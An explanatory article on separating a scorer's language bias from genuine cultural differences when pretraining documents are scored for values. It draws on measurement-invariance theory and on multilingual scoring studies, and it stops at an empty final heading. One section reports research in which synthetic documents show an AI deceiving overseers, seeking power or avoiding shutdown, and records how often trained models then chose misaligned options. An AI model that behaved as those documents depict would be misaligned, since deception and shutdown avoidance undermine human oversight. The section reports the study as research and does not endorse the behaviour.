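# Telling a scorer's language bias from real cultural differences when documents are scored for values

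## What is being scored, and why might scores differ between languages?

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a language model first learns. The model is trained to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text, and it picks up whatever knowledge and habits help it predict. The developer then trains it to act as an assistant on a far smaller set of conversations. Most of a corpus comes from the web. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, draws on the web archive Common Crawl. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues count 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2 in *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026).

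Nobody can read that many documents, so developers have models sort them, at first by quality. *PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value matched models trained on the next-best open dataset on a standard knowledge test, with about an eighth of the training text. Developers then added filters for harmful content, and researchers now also score documents for the values they express and how they portray AI.

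The scorer is the model that gives a document a score, either a language model or a small classifier trained on the language model's scores. The rubric is the set of written instructions that defines what each score means. The score gap is the difference between the average scores of documents in two languages.

### Why the values in a corpus matter

Much of the case for caring how a corpus portrays AI comes from an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on English text, varying only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two got ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In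 one model's documents the AI takes the misaligned action, such as deceiving overseers, seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and in the other's it takes the aligned one. The researchers then gave each model thousands of two-option scenarios and recorded how often it picked the misaligned option.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
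|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the article questions but not the textbook questions, which makes the textbook questions the stricter test. On those, extra text about misaligned AI did not change the rate, while text about aligned AI still cut it from 40% to 6%.

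Some of the effect survived later training. After identical assistant training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra aligned text chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra misaligned text also chose that option less often than the ordinary one, so the experiment gives more support for adding good depictions than for removing every bad one. The models are small, each condition had one training run, and a forced choice between two options is a limited measure of behaviour, but a fall from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents is still hard to dismiss.

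Tice and colleagues wrote their own documents and removed others with a blocklist, so they did not need a scorer. A developer doing something similar with real pages in fifty languages needs one, because a list of English terms will match little Korean text.

Researchers use scores to choose which documents to alter or train on. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a safety scorer over their corpus, then inserted a short first-person reflection, based on a written constitution of values, into every document it marked as harmful and into an equal quantity of benign text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these reflections from the start of pretraining chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*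 (2026), a model scores each web document separately for how well it would serve as an assistant's answer and for harmful, coercive or otherwise misaligned content. The scores are used to select text for fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training.

### How a document gets its score

In the usual method, which Idahl and colleagues trace to the educational filter of 2024, the developer writes a rubric and has a large language model score a sample of documents by it. The developer then trains a small classifier, which takes little compute to run, to reproduce those scores and runs it over the whole corpus. Finally, the developer sets a cut-off, keeps the documents on one side of it, and removes the rest or treats them differently.

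*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) includes its full rubric. Scores run from 0 to 5, and a higher score means less safe text.

| Mark | Label | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Respectful language; no adult themes, violence or illegal activity |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity; non-explicit references to alcohol or romance |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults; mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer; brief mentions of political or religious beliefs |
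| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes about social groups; non-graphic sexual content; moderate violence |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs; extremist beliefs; conspiracy theories; encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech; threats; instructions for illegal or harmful acts |

A text gets the highest mark that applies to it; marks are not added together. In the rubric's worked example, a single sentence whose writer thinks "we should overthrow the government" because its members are corrupt and uncaring gets a 4 for advocating an illegal act. A passing mention of someone's religion is enough for a 2, the same mark as a minor personal insult. These marks are judgments, and other people might have assigned different ones.

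GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, marked part of FineWeb by this rubric and gave a brief reason for each mark. Maini and colleagues built the small classifier by adding a final layer to an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The added layer converts those numbers into one of the six marks. Web text that has already passed a filter contains few harmful pages, so they mixed in 3,000 examples each from the forum 4chan and two collections of toxic language. Because they preferred false alarms to missed harm, they also made every example marked above 0 count a hundred times as heavily as an example marked 0 when training the larger encoders.

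The comparison covered five encoders, two of them multilingual. The released classifier is built on gte-large-en-v1.5, an English encoder. It will still give a score to a page in Indonesian, but there is little reason to expect that score to reflect the page's meaning.

Scores can be badly wrong even in English. Before settling on their method, Maini and colleagues tried several small language models as scorers. Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 where both GPT-4o-mini and human annotators gave a 0. One Llama model gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, apparently because the writer jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends radiation at people. A small Qwen model gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

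In a later outside trial, Minder and colleagues ran the released classifier over a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens and treated the 4.7% of documents that scored 3 or above as harmful. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, re-score a sample. Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, Opus confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, search-engine spam, chemical safety sheets and source code. The audit compares one model with another and covers only flagged documents, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

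The classifier's false alarms cluster in certain kinds of page, such as registration records and spam. If the crawl of one language contains more of these pages than the crawl of another, its average will look worse for reasons unrelated to the language or its speakers' culture.

### Scoring in many languages

Idahl and colleagues built the broadest open system for annotating documents across languages. Their propella-1 models, which have up to 4 billion parameters and support 57 languages, describe each document by 18 properties, including writing quality, educational value, depth of reasoning, commercial bias, safety, the presence of personal information, and the region a text concerns. Several frontier language models produced the training labels using a rubric of about 8,000 words, which includes advice on particular languages, such as what word count to expect in Turkish or Finnish and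 how to judge politeness levels in Japanese. English makes up 35% of the training data. Spanish, Italian, French, German and Polish have about 4% each, and nearly every other language has less than 1%.

To check the results, the team had Gemini-3-Pro, one of Google's large models, label 3,000 test documents, and measured how closely propella-1 agreed. The overall figure combines three measures:

overall = 11/17 × (average agreement on the 11 graded properties) + 1/17 × (accuracy on the one yes-or-no property) + 5/17 × (average overlap on the 5 properties that allow several labels)

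Weighted kappa measures agreement on the graded properties, correcting for chance and penalising large disagreements more than small ones. "Accuracy" on the yes-or-no property is an F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.779, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and beat much larger general-purpose models.

This is good evidence that a small model can imitate a large one, but weak evidence that the labels are equally right in every language. Suppose frontier models tend to underrate Finnish prose. Propella-1 would learn that bias from the labels they supplied, Gemini-3-Pro might well share it, and the two would agree closely. Idahl and colleagues raise this problem, and add that their test samples for individual languages may be too small to reveal such variation. An even split would give each language about 53 documents. They have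 released over three billion annotations, so far for English and 14 other European languages, and report that six languages processed in the same way had different quality profiles.

The 18 properties that propella-1 scores include safety and quality, but none is a moral value. The closest is content safety, which has five levels from "safe" to "illegal". None of the properties covers how AI is portrayed.

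As of December 2026, no published dataset appears to score every document in a multilingual corpus for its values or its depiction of AI. *FineWeb-CLaR*, from September 2026, comes closest. Al Ghussin and colleagues used web addresses to assign a region to about a quarter of their 30.9 billion documents. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 language-region pairs, grouped the samples into topics, and matched each topic to one of 14 cultural categories, four of which concern values. For instance, they put a topic about Christianity in American English under general values. Each label applies to a whole topic and describes what its pages are about, so a sermon and an attack on that sermon could easily share a label.

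The labels are also unreliable. Two people who coded 100 topics by hand agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance. The automatic labels matched the pair's agreed answers about 22% of the time.

Work that does label the values in a text is much smaller. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a method for collecting 10,000 passages per language from a multilingual web corpus and rating them on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include security, tradition and benevolence. Its multilingual version leaves out the human correction used for the main database. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) describes the ValuesML collection, which has human labels for the same 19 values but contains about 3,000 news articles and political manifestos.

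Toxicity scoring is further along than scoring for values. For the open multilingual model Apertus, *Apertus* (2025) trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. Each of these languages therefore lost the same share of its documents, whether its scores differed from the others' because of classifier bias or because of a real difference in toxicity. Languages with little text online were not filtered.

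Few studies have directly examined value scoring across languages, so most of the evidence on how scorers behave in different languages comes from scoring text for quality, toxicity or hate speech, and from asking models for moral judgments. Those findings may not apply to value scores.

### Three sources of a score gap

In an invented example, a developer scores 100,000 English pages and 100,000 Indonesian pages on the values they express, from 0 (worst) to 5 (best). The English pages average 3.6 and the Indonesian pages 3.1, a score gap of 0.5.

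A cut-off can turn a half-mark gap between languages into a large difference in how many pages are kept. Suppose the marks in each language follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer keeps pages that score 4 or above. About 34% of the English pages are kept, but only about 18% of the Indonesian ones. The next model will learn from a share of the Indonesian web roughly half as large as its share of the English web, so it matters a good deal where the gap came from.

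A difference in scores may come from the scorer. Perhaps an Indonesian page would have scored higher if the same content had been in English, because the scorer learned mostly from English examples and handles Indonesian less well. This is scorer language bias, a change in score caused by the language of a text when its content is the same.

A difference in scores may come from the documents. The two sets of pages could differ in culture, genre or topic, and even a flawless scorer would then report different averages. This need not reveal anything about Indonesian values, since one sample may simply contain more shop listings and fewer essays. Web text in a smaller language can also come largely from very few sites. In 34% of the language-and-region pairings that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined, more than half the documents came from a single web domain. A single language can also span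 several cultures. The mix of cultural topics differed between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and between Indian and American English, by far more than chance variation in the method could explain.

The gap may also come from norms built into the rubric. People in two cultures may judge the same content differently (a norm difference), and a rubric usually reflects one side's judgment. Suppose the rubric gives high marks to pages praising independence from one's parents and middling marks to pages praising obedience to them. If obedience is the more common theme in the Indonesian sample, the Indonesian average falls, even though the scorer has read every page correctly and followed the rubric exactly. Many Indonesian readers might have given the obedience pages the higher marks. Rubric norms create a gap only when the documents also differ in content, with one language's pages containing more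 of a theme that the rubric marks down. The safety rubric of Maini and colleagues would lower scores in this way for any language whose web pages mention religion more often.

The three can also occur together and offset one another. If a scorer is biased against Indonesian by 0.8, but the content of the Indonesian pages deserves 0.3 more than that of the English pages, the result is the same gap of 0.5. If the bias were 0.3, the two averages would be equal, and the developer would probably never think to look for a bias.

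## Should a value score be the same in every language?

The developer whose Indonesian pages averaged half a mark below the English ones could close the gap by adding half a mark to every Indonesian page. This would correct the scores if the scorer had been marking Indonesian down. But if the Indonesian pages had different content, it would introduce a bias, because an Indonesian page would then outscore an English page with the same content.

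Invariance means that the same content gets the same score in every language. It is easily confused with a different demand, that every language should have the same average score. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, a review of how survey researchers handle the problem, that invariance makes scores comparable, and that comparable scores may still be unequal. *Measurement invariance of Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder symptom criteria* (2024) uses the analogy of a weighing scale. Before comparing the weights of boys and girls, a researcher should check that the scale gives the same reading for a boy and a girl of the same weight. A scale that passes this check may still show that the boys are heavier.

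The half-mark gap can arise without bias. Suppose every page deserves either a 4 or a 2, and the scorer gives the correct mark in both languages. If 80% of the English pages and 55% of the Indonesian pages deserve a 4, the English average is 3.6 and the Indonesian average is 3.1.

The Apertus toxicity filter removed the same share of pages from each language it covered, regardless of how toxic the pages really were, which is close to requiring equal average scores across languages. This does at least protect a language from a scorer that marks all its pages down by the same amount, because the pages within that language stay in the same order.

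### The psychologists' definition

Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, because they cannot observe a trait such as agreeableness directly and have to infer it from answers to questions. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, give a general definition that they credit to the psychometrician Mellenbergh:

p(Y | Z, X) = p(Y | Z), whatever Z and X happen to be

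Y stands for the answers, Z for the trait, X for some other variable such as group membership, and p for the probability distribution. Once the trait is known, knowing the group does not change which answers to expect. In Adolf and colleagues' example, Z is agreeableness and X is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. If the questionnaire is invariant, two equally agreeable people get the same scores, apart from random error, however much either wants to impress. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, uses a 1993 definition of the same form.

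For a scorer, Y is the score, Z is how much of the value the document really contains, and X is the language. The definition restricts how scores behave among documents with the same Z. It leaves open how many documents of each kind a language has. The average for a language combines the two:

average score = sum over all levels z of (share of the language's documents at level z) × (expected score at level z)

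Invariance requires each type of page to have the same expected score in every language, but the share of each type can be anything. In the example with two types of page, the expected scores were 4 and 2 in both languages and only the shares differed. Zhang and Andersson (2026) describe the same requirement in terms of causes in *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models*. They allow group membership to be related to the trait, but not to influence the answers in any other way.

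The definition covers the whole distribution of scores, not only the average. Equal expected scores are enough for comparing averages across languages, but not for comparing how many documents pass a developer's cut-off. Suppose a set of documents all deserve a 3, and their English and Indonesian versions both average 3, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 in English and 1 in Indonesian because the scorer is less precise in Indonesian. If the scores follow a bell curve and the developer keeps everything at 4 or above, about 2% of the English versions and 16% of the Indonesian versions will pass.

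Researchers also distinguish weaker and stronger forms of invariance, using a model that Leitgöb and colleagues set out for survey answers:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the starting point, and the loading is how steeply answers rise with the trait. If the intercept for Indonesian is 0.3 lower, every Indonesian page scores 0.3 lower. If the loading is smaller, very good and very bad Indonesian pages get similar scores. With equal loadings (metric invariance), a researcher can compare associations, such as whether older pages express more of a value in both languages. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts (scalar invariance). A score gap is a difference between averages, so a developer needs at least approximate scalar invariance to interpret it.

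### Faults in one criterion, and faults in the rater

Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance in a single question. In Zhang and Andersson's example, two students with the same reading ability have different chances of giving a certain answer because they belong to different cohorts. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using translated mathematics and general-knowledge tests taken by about a hundred language models. They first allowed for some languages being harder overall, then checked whether particular questions still became harder or easier in translation. They traced the instability to specific questions, not to whole languages. In a value rubric, the counterpart of a question is a single criterion. A scorer might treat Indonesian and English alike on honesty and violence but mark Indonesian pages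 down on respect for individual choice, and the total score would not show which criterion caused the difference.

Differential rater functioning is a fault in whoever gives the marks. A strict rater does no harm to a comparison if the strictness is the same for everybody. The trouble starts when strictness varies with the group. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate up to 5,990 social media comments for hate speech, and analysed the choice between each answer and the next less hateful one:

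log-odds of the more hateful answer = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − the rater's threshold − threshold for that answer − adjustment for this rater and this target group

They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at values calculated from human ratings, so the last term measures any change in a model's strictness when a comment targets a particular group. Of 126 such changes, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments aimed at Muslims as more hateful than their general strictness would predict, and they mostly rated comments aimed at gay people as less hateful than it would predict.

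The comments were largely in English, so this is evidence that model scorers can have the fault, but not that they have it across languages. If the language of the text replaced the target group, though, the last term would measure scorer language bias. The human anchor would then need care, because if Indonesian raters set the reference values for Indonesian comments and American raters set those for English ones, a difference in norms between the two panels would look like scorer bias.

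### One essay and three kinds of score

Invariance means that documents with the same content get the same score, but some scores should depend on more than content. A descriptive score records which values a text contains, without judging them. A fixed-standard verdict rates how good or harmful the text is by one standard applied everywhere. A local-standard verdict rates it by the norms of the community it was written for.

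A Hindi magazine might publish an essay for readers in an Indian town where most parents arrange their children's marriages and expect the children to consent. The writer urges a daughter to defer to her parents, who know her well and have met the young man's family, but says she may refuse a man she dislikes.

For a descriptive score, the developer might have the scorer rate how strongly the text endorses deference to parents about marriage, from 0 for not at all to 5 for complete deference. Suppose the essay gets a 4 rather than a 5 because the daughter may refuse. It should get a 4 in every language, whoever reads it. If an accurate English translation gets a 3, the scorer has made an error in at least one language, and no difference between Indian and English-speaking cultures can justify the discrepancy.

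The wording of a descriptive rubric can keep a value score from being the same in every language. A scorer that rates how "traditional" the essay is must compare it with something, and what is traditional in one place is ordinary in another. Shalom Schwartz, whose list of basic values several text-scoring projects use, held that researchers should not compare cultures on values whose meanings differ between them, as *Clusters of cultures* (2016) notes. A criterion about what the essay tells the daughter to do is safer than one about how traditional the essay is.

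Now suppose the developer wants the essay scored by a fixed standard, under which adults should choose their spouses free of family pressure. The essay gets a 2 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 5 (best), and it should get a 2 in every language. A reader in the town who thinks it deserves a 4 disagrees with the standard. The scorer has applied that standard correctly, so the result is not scorer language bias.

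A fixed standard can take circumstances into account. If the standard is to prevent harm, the same essay may deserve a worse score where a daughter who refuses risks violence than where she risks only some tension with her family. The rubric then has to specify which facts about the readers count. If those facts stay the same, changing the language should not change the score.

For a local-standard verdict, the scorer rates how acceptable the essay is by the norms of its intended readers. In the town it might get a 4. If a publisher commissions an English version for general readers in New Zealand, it might get a 2, and the fall of two marks would be correct, because the intended audience has changed. Invariance still applies, but only between texts with the same audience:

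expected score given (content, audience, language) = expected score given (content, audience)

| Kind of score | Hindi original, for the town | English translation, for English readers in the same town | English version, for general readers in New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: endorses deference | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed-standard verdict | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Local-standard verdict | 4 | 4 | 2 |

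The middle version has a new language but the same audience, and none of its scores should differ from those of the original.

### Who is a translation for?

Each English version in the table has a chosen audience, but a researcher who machine-translates the Hindi essay to test a scorer hasn't chosen one. Under a literal reading of the rubric, the audience is still the town, because the essay was written for people there. But the scorer is given only the English text and may well judge it by what English speakers in general would accept. If the mark then falls from 4 to 2, the scorer may be biased between the languages, or it may have guessed an audience and sensibly applied that audience's norms. The researcher can't tell which from the two marks alone, but can remove much of the doubt by naming the audience in the instructions for both versions.

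Letting the scorer infer a page's audience from its language would be unwise. Indian and American pages can both be in English but have different mixes of cultural topics, and Al Ghussin and colleagues could not tell the region of most of their documents. For most pages in a crawl, judging by local standards would therefore require guessing the intended readers.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) make the fullest case for scoring by audience in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, though their subject is toxicity, not values in general. They describe an event by its message, context and audience, and give it two scores from 0 to 1, one for how far the audience perceives a violation of its norms and one for how much stress this causes. In their example, an abusive message in Chinese ranks low on toxicity when the recipient cannot read Chinese, since that person perceives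 no violation and feels no stress, but it would become toxic if it reached someone who understood it. Berezin and colleagues add that existing detectors are already built on some set of norms, which their designers chose through the training data, the guidelines and the selection of annotators, and they want designers to declare that choice.

It seems right for any verdict based on a local standard to state which norms it uses. Measuring toxicity by the audience's stress is more doubtful. A tract that degrades an ethnic minority may not stress the like-minded people it was written for, so a developer would have to count the minority as part of the audience to get a sensible answer. The essay raises the same difficulty because "the town" includes parents and daughters, who may not agree.

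### The dispute among survey researchers

Some survey researchers think that the demand for invariance has gone too far. Much of the argument concerns the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, and the indexes that Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart built from the answers. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), Rudnev reports that he and a colleague tried to test one of these, the index of self-expression values, across countries. There was so much non-invariance that their models never converged. By the usual rule, researchers should then not compare countries' averages on the index. Welzel replied, in a response Rudnev posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), that the rule leads scholars to discard measures that have strong and meaningful links with the things they should be linked with.

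Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart (2021) developed this into a general attack in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem with Misconceived Causes*. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied with *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. Both sides were writing about human respondents, and their arguments hold up quite differently when a language model does the measuring.

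Welzel argues that a value index is a total of chosen parts, not a sign of a single hidden trait, so the parts need not correlate. Bratt (2025), who reviews the dispute in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example that adding up the units of alcohol a person drinks is a sound measure of drinking even if beer drinkers never touch wine. Sokolov (2021) points out in *Comparability of Formative Measures* that the conventional statistical tests cannot be used to judge the quality of such an index, because they rely on correlations between the parts. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and co-authors give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way and ignore that doing so leaves fewer ways to check the measure.

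A rubric with several criteria fits Welzel's description fairly well, because a developer chose the criteria and the rule for combining them. If honesty and kindness go together in English pages but not in Indonesian ones, that isn't evidence of a biased scorer. But the argument doesn't justify scoring the same essay 4 in Hindi and 3 in English. Similarly, a total of alcohol units is useless for comparing countries if interviewers in one country count a glass of wine as two units and interviewers in the other count it as one.

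Welzel and his colleagues also hold that much non-invariance is a mathematical artefact. They argue that on a scale with fixed ends, a difference in group averages is enough to produce non-invariance. Their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023), supports this with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration. Suppose two yes-or-no criteria each apply to half the pages in one language. The correlation between them can be as high as 1. If in another language one criterion applies to half the pages and the other to a tenth, the correlation cannot exceed one third, even when every page that meets the rarer criterion also meets the more common one. Meuleman and colleagues answer that methods designed for ordered categories can deal with answers that cluster at the end of a scale.

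This warning also applies to scorers. Harm scores cluster near the bottom of their scale because most web pages are harmless, and the patterns among criteria could easily differ between languages without any bias. The lower limit of the scale can also hide bias. On a harm scale that starts at 0, a page that scores 0 in English cannot score lower in Indonesian, so a test on harmless pages would never catch a scorer that is too lenient in Indonesian.

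The argument from averaging carries over worst. As Bratt reports it, Welzel and co-authors reason that most measurement error is random, so that errors cancel in a country's average even if individual answers are unreliable. For a scorer the average breaks down like this:

average score = average true level + bias for that language + average random error

With 100,000 pages and random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the last term will typically be around 0.003, but a bias of 0.3 will not shrink. Survey respondents make many of their mistakes independently, although a badly translated question can mislead all of them in the same direction. A single scorer reads every page, so it is likely to repeat any mistake it makes about Indonesian.

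Running the scorer repeatedly does not help either. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model annotated submissions to public consultations five times, and the mean and median of the five runs differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 5. This steadiness does not establish what the scores measure. Whether a text mentions AI safety, for example, is a poor guide to how worried its author is about it. Averaging over different models may cancel some errors but can also hide them, since *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that prompts in the target language raised some models' scores and lowered others' on the same content.

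Welzel cares most about judging a measure by its links with the outside world. Welzel and Inglehart (2015) had already proposed in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that such links should be the main criterion of validity. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this is circular, because a correlation across countries means little unless the measure is already comparable across them. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues (2023) use simulations and World Values Survey data to argue that results can agree with theory and still contain systematic bias.

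The objection is even stronger for a machine scorer. Suppose pages in a certain language score high on deference to parents, and surveys find that its speakers value deference. This agreement does not by itself confirm the scores, because a language model has probably been trained on a good deal of text about which nations are supposed to be deferential, and a scorer that relied on that reputation instead of the page would produce the same agreement. The problem is smaller with survey respondents, since most of them have not read the theory that their answers will be used to test.

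Other critics worry more about the effect on research. Bratt quotes the psychologists Funder and Gardiner, who in 2024 called the prohibitionist tone of the discussion "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They feared that researchers who collect data in several countries would end up worse off than those who study only their own campus. Bratt's results give them some support. Using answers about trust from 546,954 people in 39 European countries, he found that simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for non-invariance, though the simple averages tended to understate the uncertainty.

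The worry about incentives applies to developers too. A rule that nobody may score a language until the scorer has passed every test in it would favour English and leave smaller languages unfiltered or out of the corpus. Setting a tolerance seems more sensible. A bias of 0.05 hardly affects the reading of a half-mark gap, while a bias of 0.3 changes it completely. Survey methodologists have also moved towards tolerances. According to Bratt, the inventors of one widely used method at first suggested that comparisons usually remain valid when up to 20% of the measurement parameters differ between groups, and later allowed more. That percentage was meant for questionnaires, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a scorer, where one bad criterion with a heavy weight could produce a whole gap.

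Critics are also right that passing a test of invariance does not prove that a measure is sound. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) argue in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* that meaningful comparisons do not require invariance, and that a statistical test cannot replace the harder work of showing that a measure means the same thing in each group. For example, a scorer that rated pages only by counting their polite words might be consistent across languages, but it would still not be measuring benevolence.

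The dispute is unresolved. *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* (2026) takes a middle position, treating an invariant measure as the ideal but accepting that some comparisons may have to do without one. Part of the case for leniency, however, is that the problem is hard to solve in surveys. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) argues that the standard test doesn't show why invariance fails, and a survey researcher can't give a respondent a different upbringing and ask again. A developer testing a scorer can have a page translated, change nothing else on purpose, and score it again. The translation may introduce faults of its own, but the test takes little effort and examines the cause more directly than a survey can.

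### Can one standard apply everywhere?

Even if a scorer is perfectly invariant across languages, it is still an open question whether the standard in its rubric should apply to everyone. Moral universalists hold that at least some moral standards apply to everyone, whatever their community accepts. Moral relativists hold that a moral judgment is correct only relative to the standards of some community or outlook, and that no single set of standards is the true one.

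The universalist can argue that the norm that the daughter should defer may be her parents' and not hers, so a score for local acceptability could just record that they outnumber her. If local acceptance settled the matter, a woman campaigning against forced marriage in her own town would be wrong until the town came to agree with her. Disagreement also doesn't show that there is no right answer. People once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, and few would now conclude that both sides were correct.

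A relativist will reply that sincere, well-informed people still disagree about how much a grown child owes her parents, and that no experiment can settle the question. Every fixed standard is also written by particular people, who may easily mistake it for a neutral one if everyone around them shares it. In the example, the essay scored 2 under the fixed standard, the same score the New Zealand readers gave it. A developer who applied that standard to fifty languages would train the next model on less reasoning from communities that put more weight on family duty.

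Both positions leave the developer with decisions to make. A universalist may be right that one standard holds for everyone but wrong about what it is, so each line of the rubric needs its own defence. A universal principle can also allow different customs. For example, "do not coerce adults" rules out forced marriage but not introductions made by parents. A relativist has to decide whose norms count as local, because people disagree about identical content within countries as well as between them. Relativism also does not by itself require tolerance, because on a relativist view the duty to respect other communities' standards is itself just a standard that some communities hold. A fixed standard looks easier to defend for death threats than for advice about marriage, where a reasonable person could hold either position.

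The two sides can agree on more than this suggests. Berezin and colleagues define their measure by the violation an audience perceives and explicitly exclude moral truth. Under that definition, a local-standard verdict predicts what the people in the town would think of the essay. A universalist can accept the prediction as accurate and still deny that the town's approval makes the essay good.

Both the universalist and the relativist also need to know what the essay says before they can judge it. If the scorer finds strong endorsement of deference in the Hindi version and only moderate endorsement in an accurate English translation, the universalist will apply the right standard to an inaccurate description of the essay in at least one language. The relativist will compare the town's norms with a misreading of the text. So each has reason to want a descriptive score that stays the same across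 accurate translations, even if they never agree on a verdict.

Choosing to score deference rather than, say, hospitality reflects somebody's interests and affects the whole exercise, but it does not by itself make the scorer treat one language differently from another. Loaded words such as "respectful", "cruel" and "honourable" are more of a threat. They describe and judge at the same time, which can lead the scorer to apply norms that it may associate with a language. Even if no description is neutral, a careful rubric can do without most of these words. For example, a supporter and an opponent of arranged marriage can both check whether a page tells a daughter to accept her parents' choice when she would prefer someone else.

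## How far does a score move when only the language changes?

Several research groups have given scorers the same content in more than one language to test whether the scores change. Nearly all of these tests involved scoring answers for quality or posts for toxicity, not documents for values.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, ran the most direct test. They took questions and answers from RewardBench, which tests models that grade other models' answers, and from its multilingual version, which they describe as professionally translated. Each question comes with a better and a worse answer, and they scored the worse one because scores for good answers cluster at the top of the scale, leaving little room for a difference to appear. The test covered about 400 answers in each of 23 languages, split equally between ordinary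 chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety.

Eight scorers graded the answers. Four were language models prompted to give an "absolute quality score" from 1 to 5. The prompt didn't define any of the marks, so it was a much less detailed rubric than the ones developers use on web documents. The other four were reward models, which developers train on people's preferences between answers. Each reward model returns a single number on its own scale.

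Averaged over the four prompted models, the same answers got 3.71 in Hindi, 3.51 in Greek and 3.50 in Persian, but 3.25 in English, 3.23 in French and 3.20 in Italian. The difference between Hindi and Italian is half a mark, as large as the whole gap in the invented Indonesian example. The reward models also gave high scores to Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and gave English their lowest average. For each of the eight scorers, the differences between languages were too large to attribute to chance.

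The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online, which is surprising because models usually perform worse in those languages. Zhou and colleagues measured the amount of text by each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, and the rank correlation between that share and the reward models' average score was −0.81. The prompted models showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

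Zhou and colleagues then tested two more judges on the safety and harder chat questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, the highest and lowest language averages were 0.63 apart on safety and 0.55 apart on chat. With Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, the gaps were 1.28 and 0.71. English was among the three lowest-scoring languages in all four cases. Both judges are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, although Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on those stronger models.

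The experiment has no human scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the Hindi scores are too high or the English ones too low. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) offer a hint in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* They checked GPT-4 against 20,000 human judgments in eight languages and found that it tended to give higher scores than people did. They thought checks by native speakers were most needed for languages with little available text and those written in non-Latin scripts.

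Zhou and colleagues translated the prompt as well as the answers, so a Hindi answer came with Hindi instructions. A developer who uses one English rubric for every page has a different set-up, which can change the scores a great deal. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, four models scored texts in 27 languages, most of them human-written reference texts. Putting the instructions and rubric into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. The largest fall in any one language was 2.16 marks, in Yoruba. Gemma 3's rise may be due more to its starting point, because it gave oddly low scores under the plainest English prompt and recovered under most other prompts too. The half-mark shift that Zhou and colleagues found is the combined effect of changing the language of the text and the instructions, and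 their design can't separate the two.

### Right order, different scale

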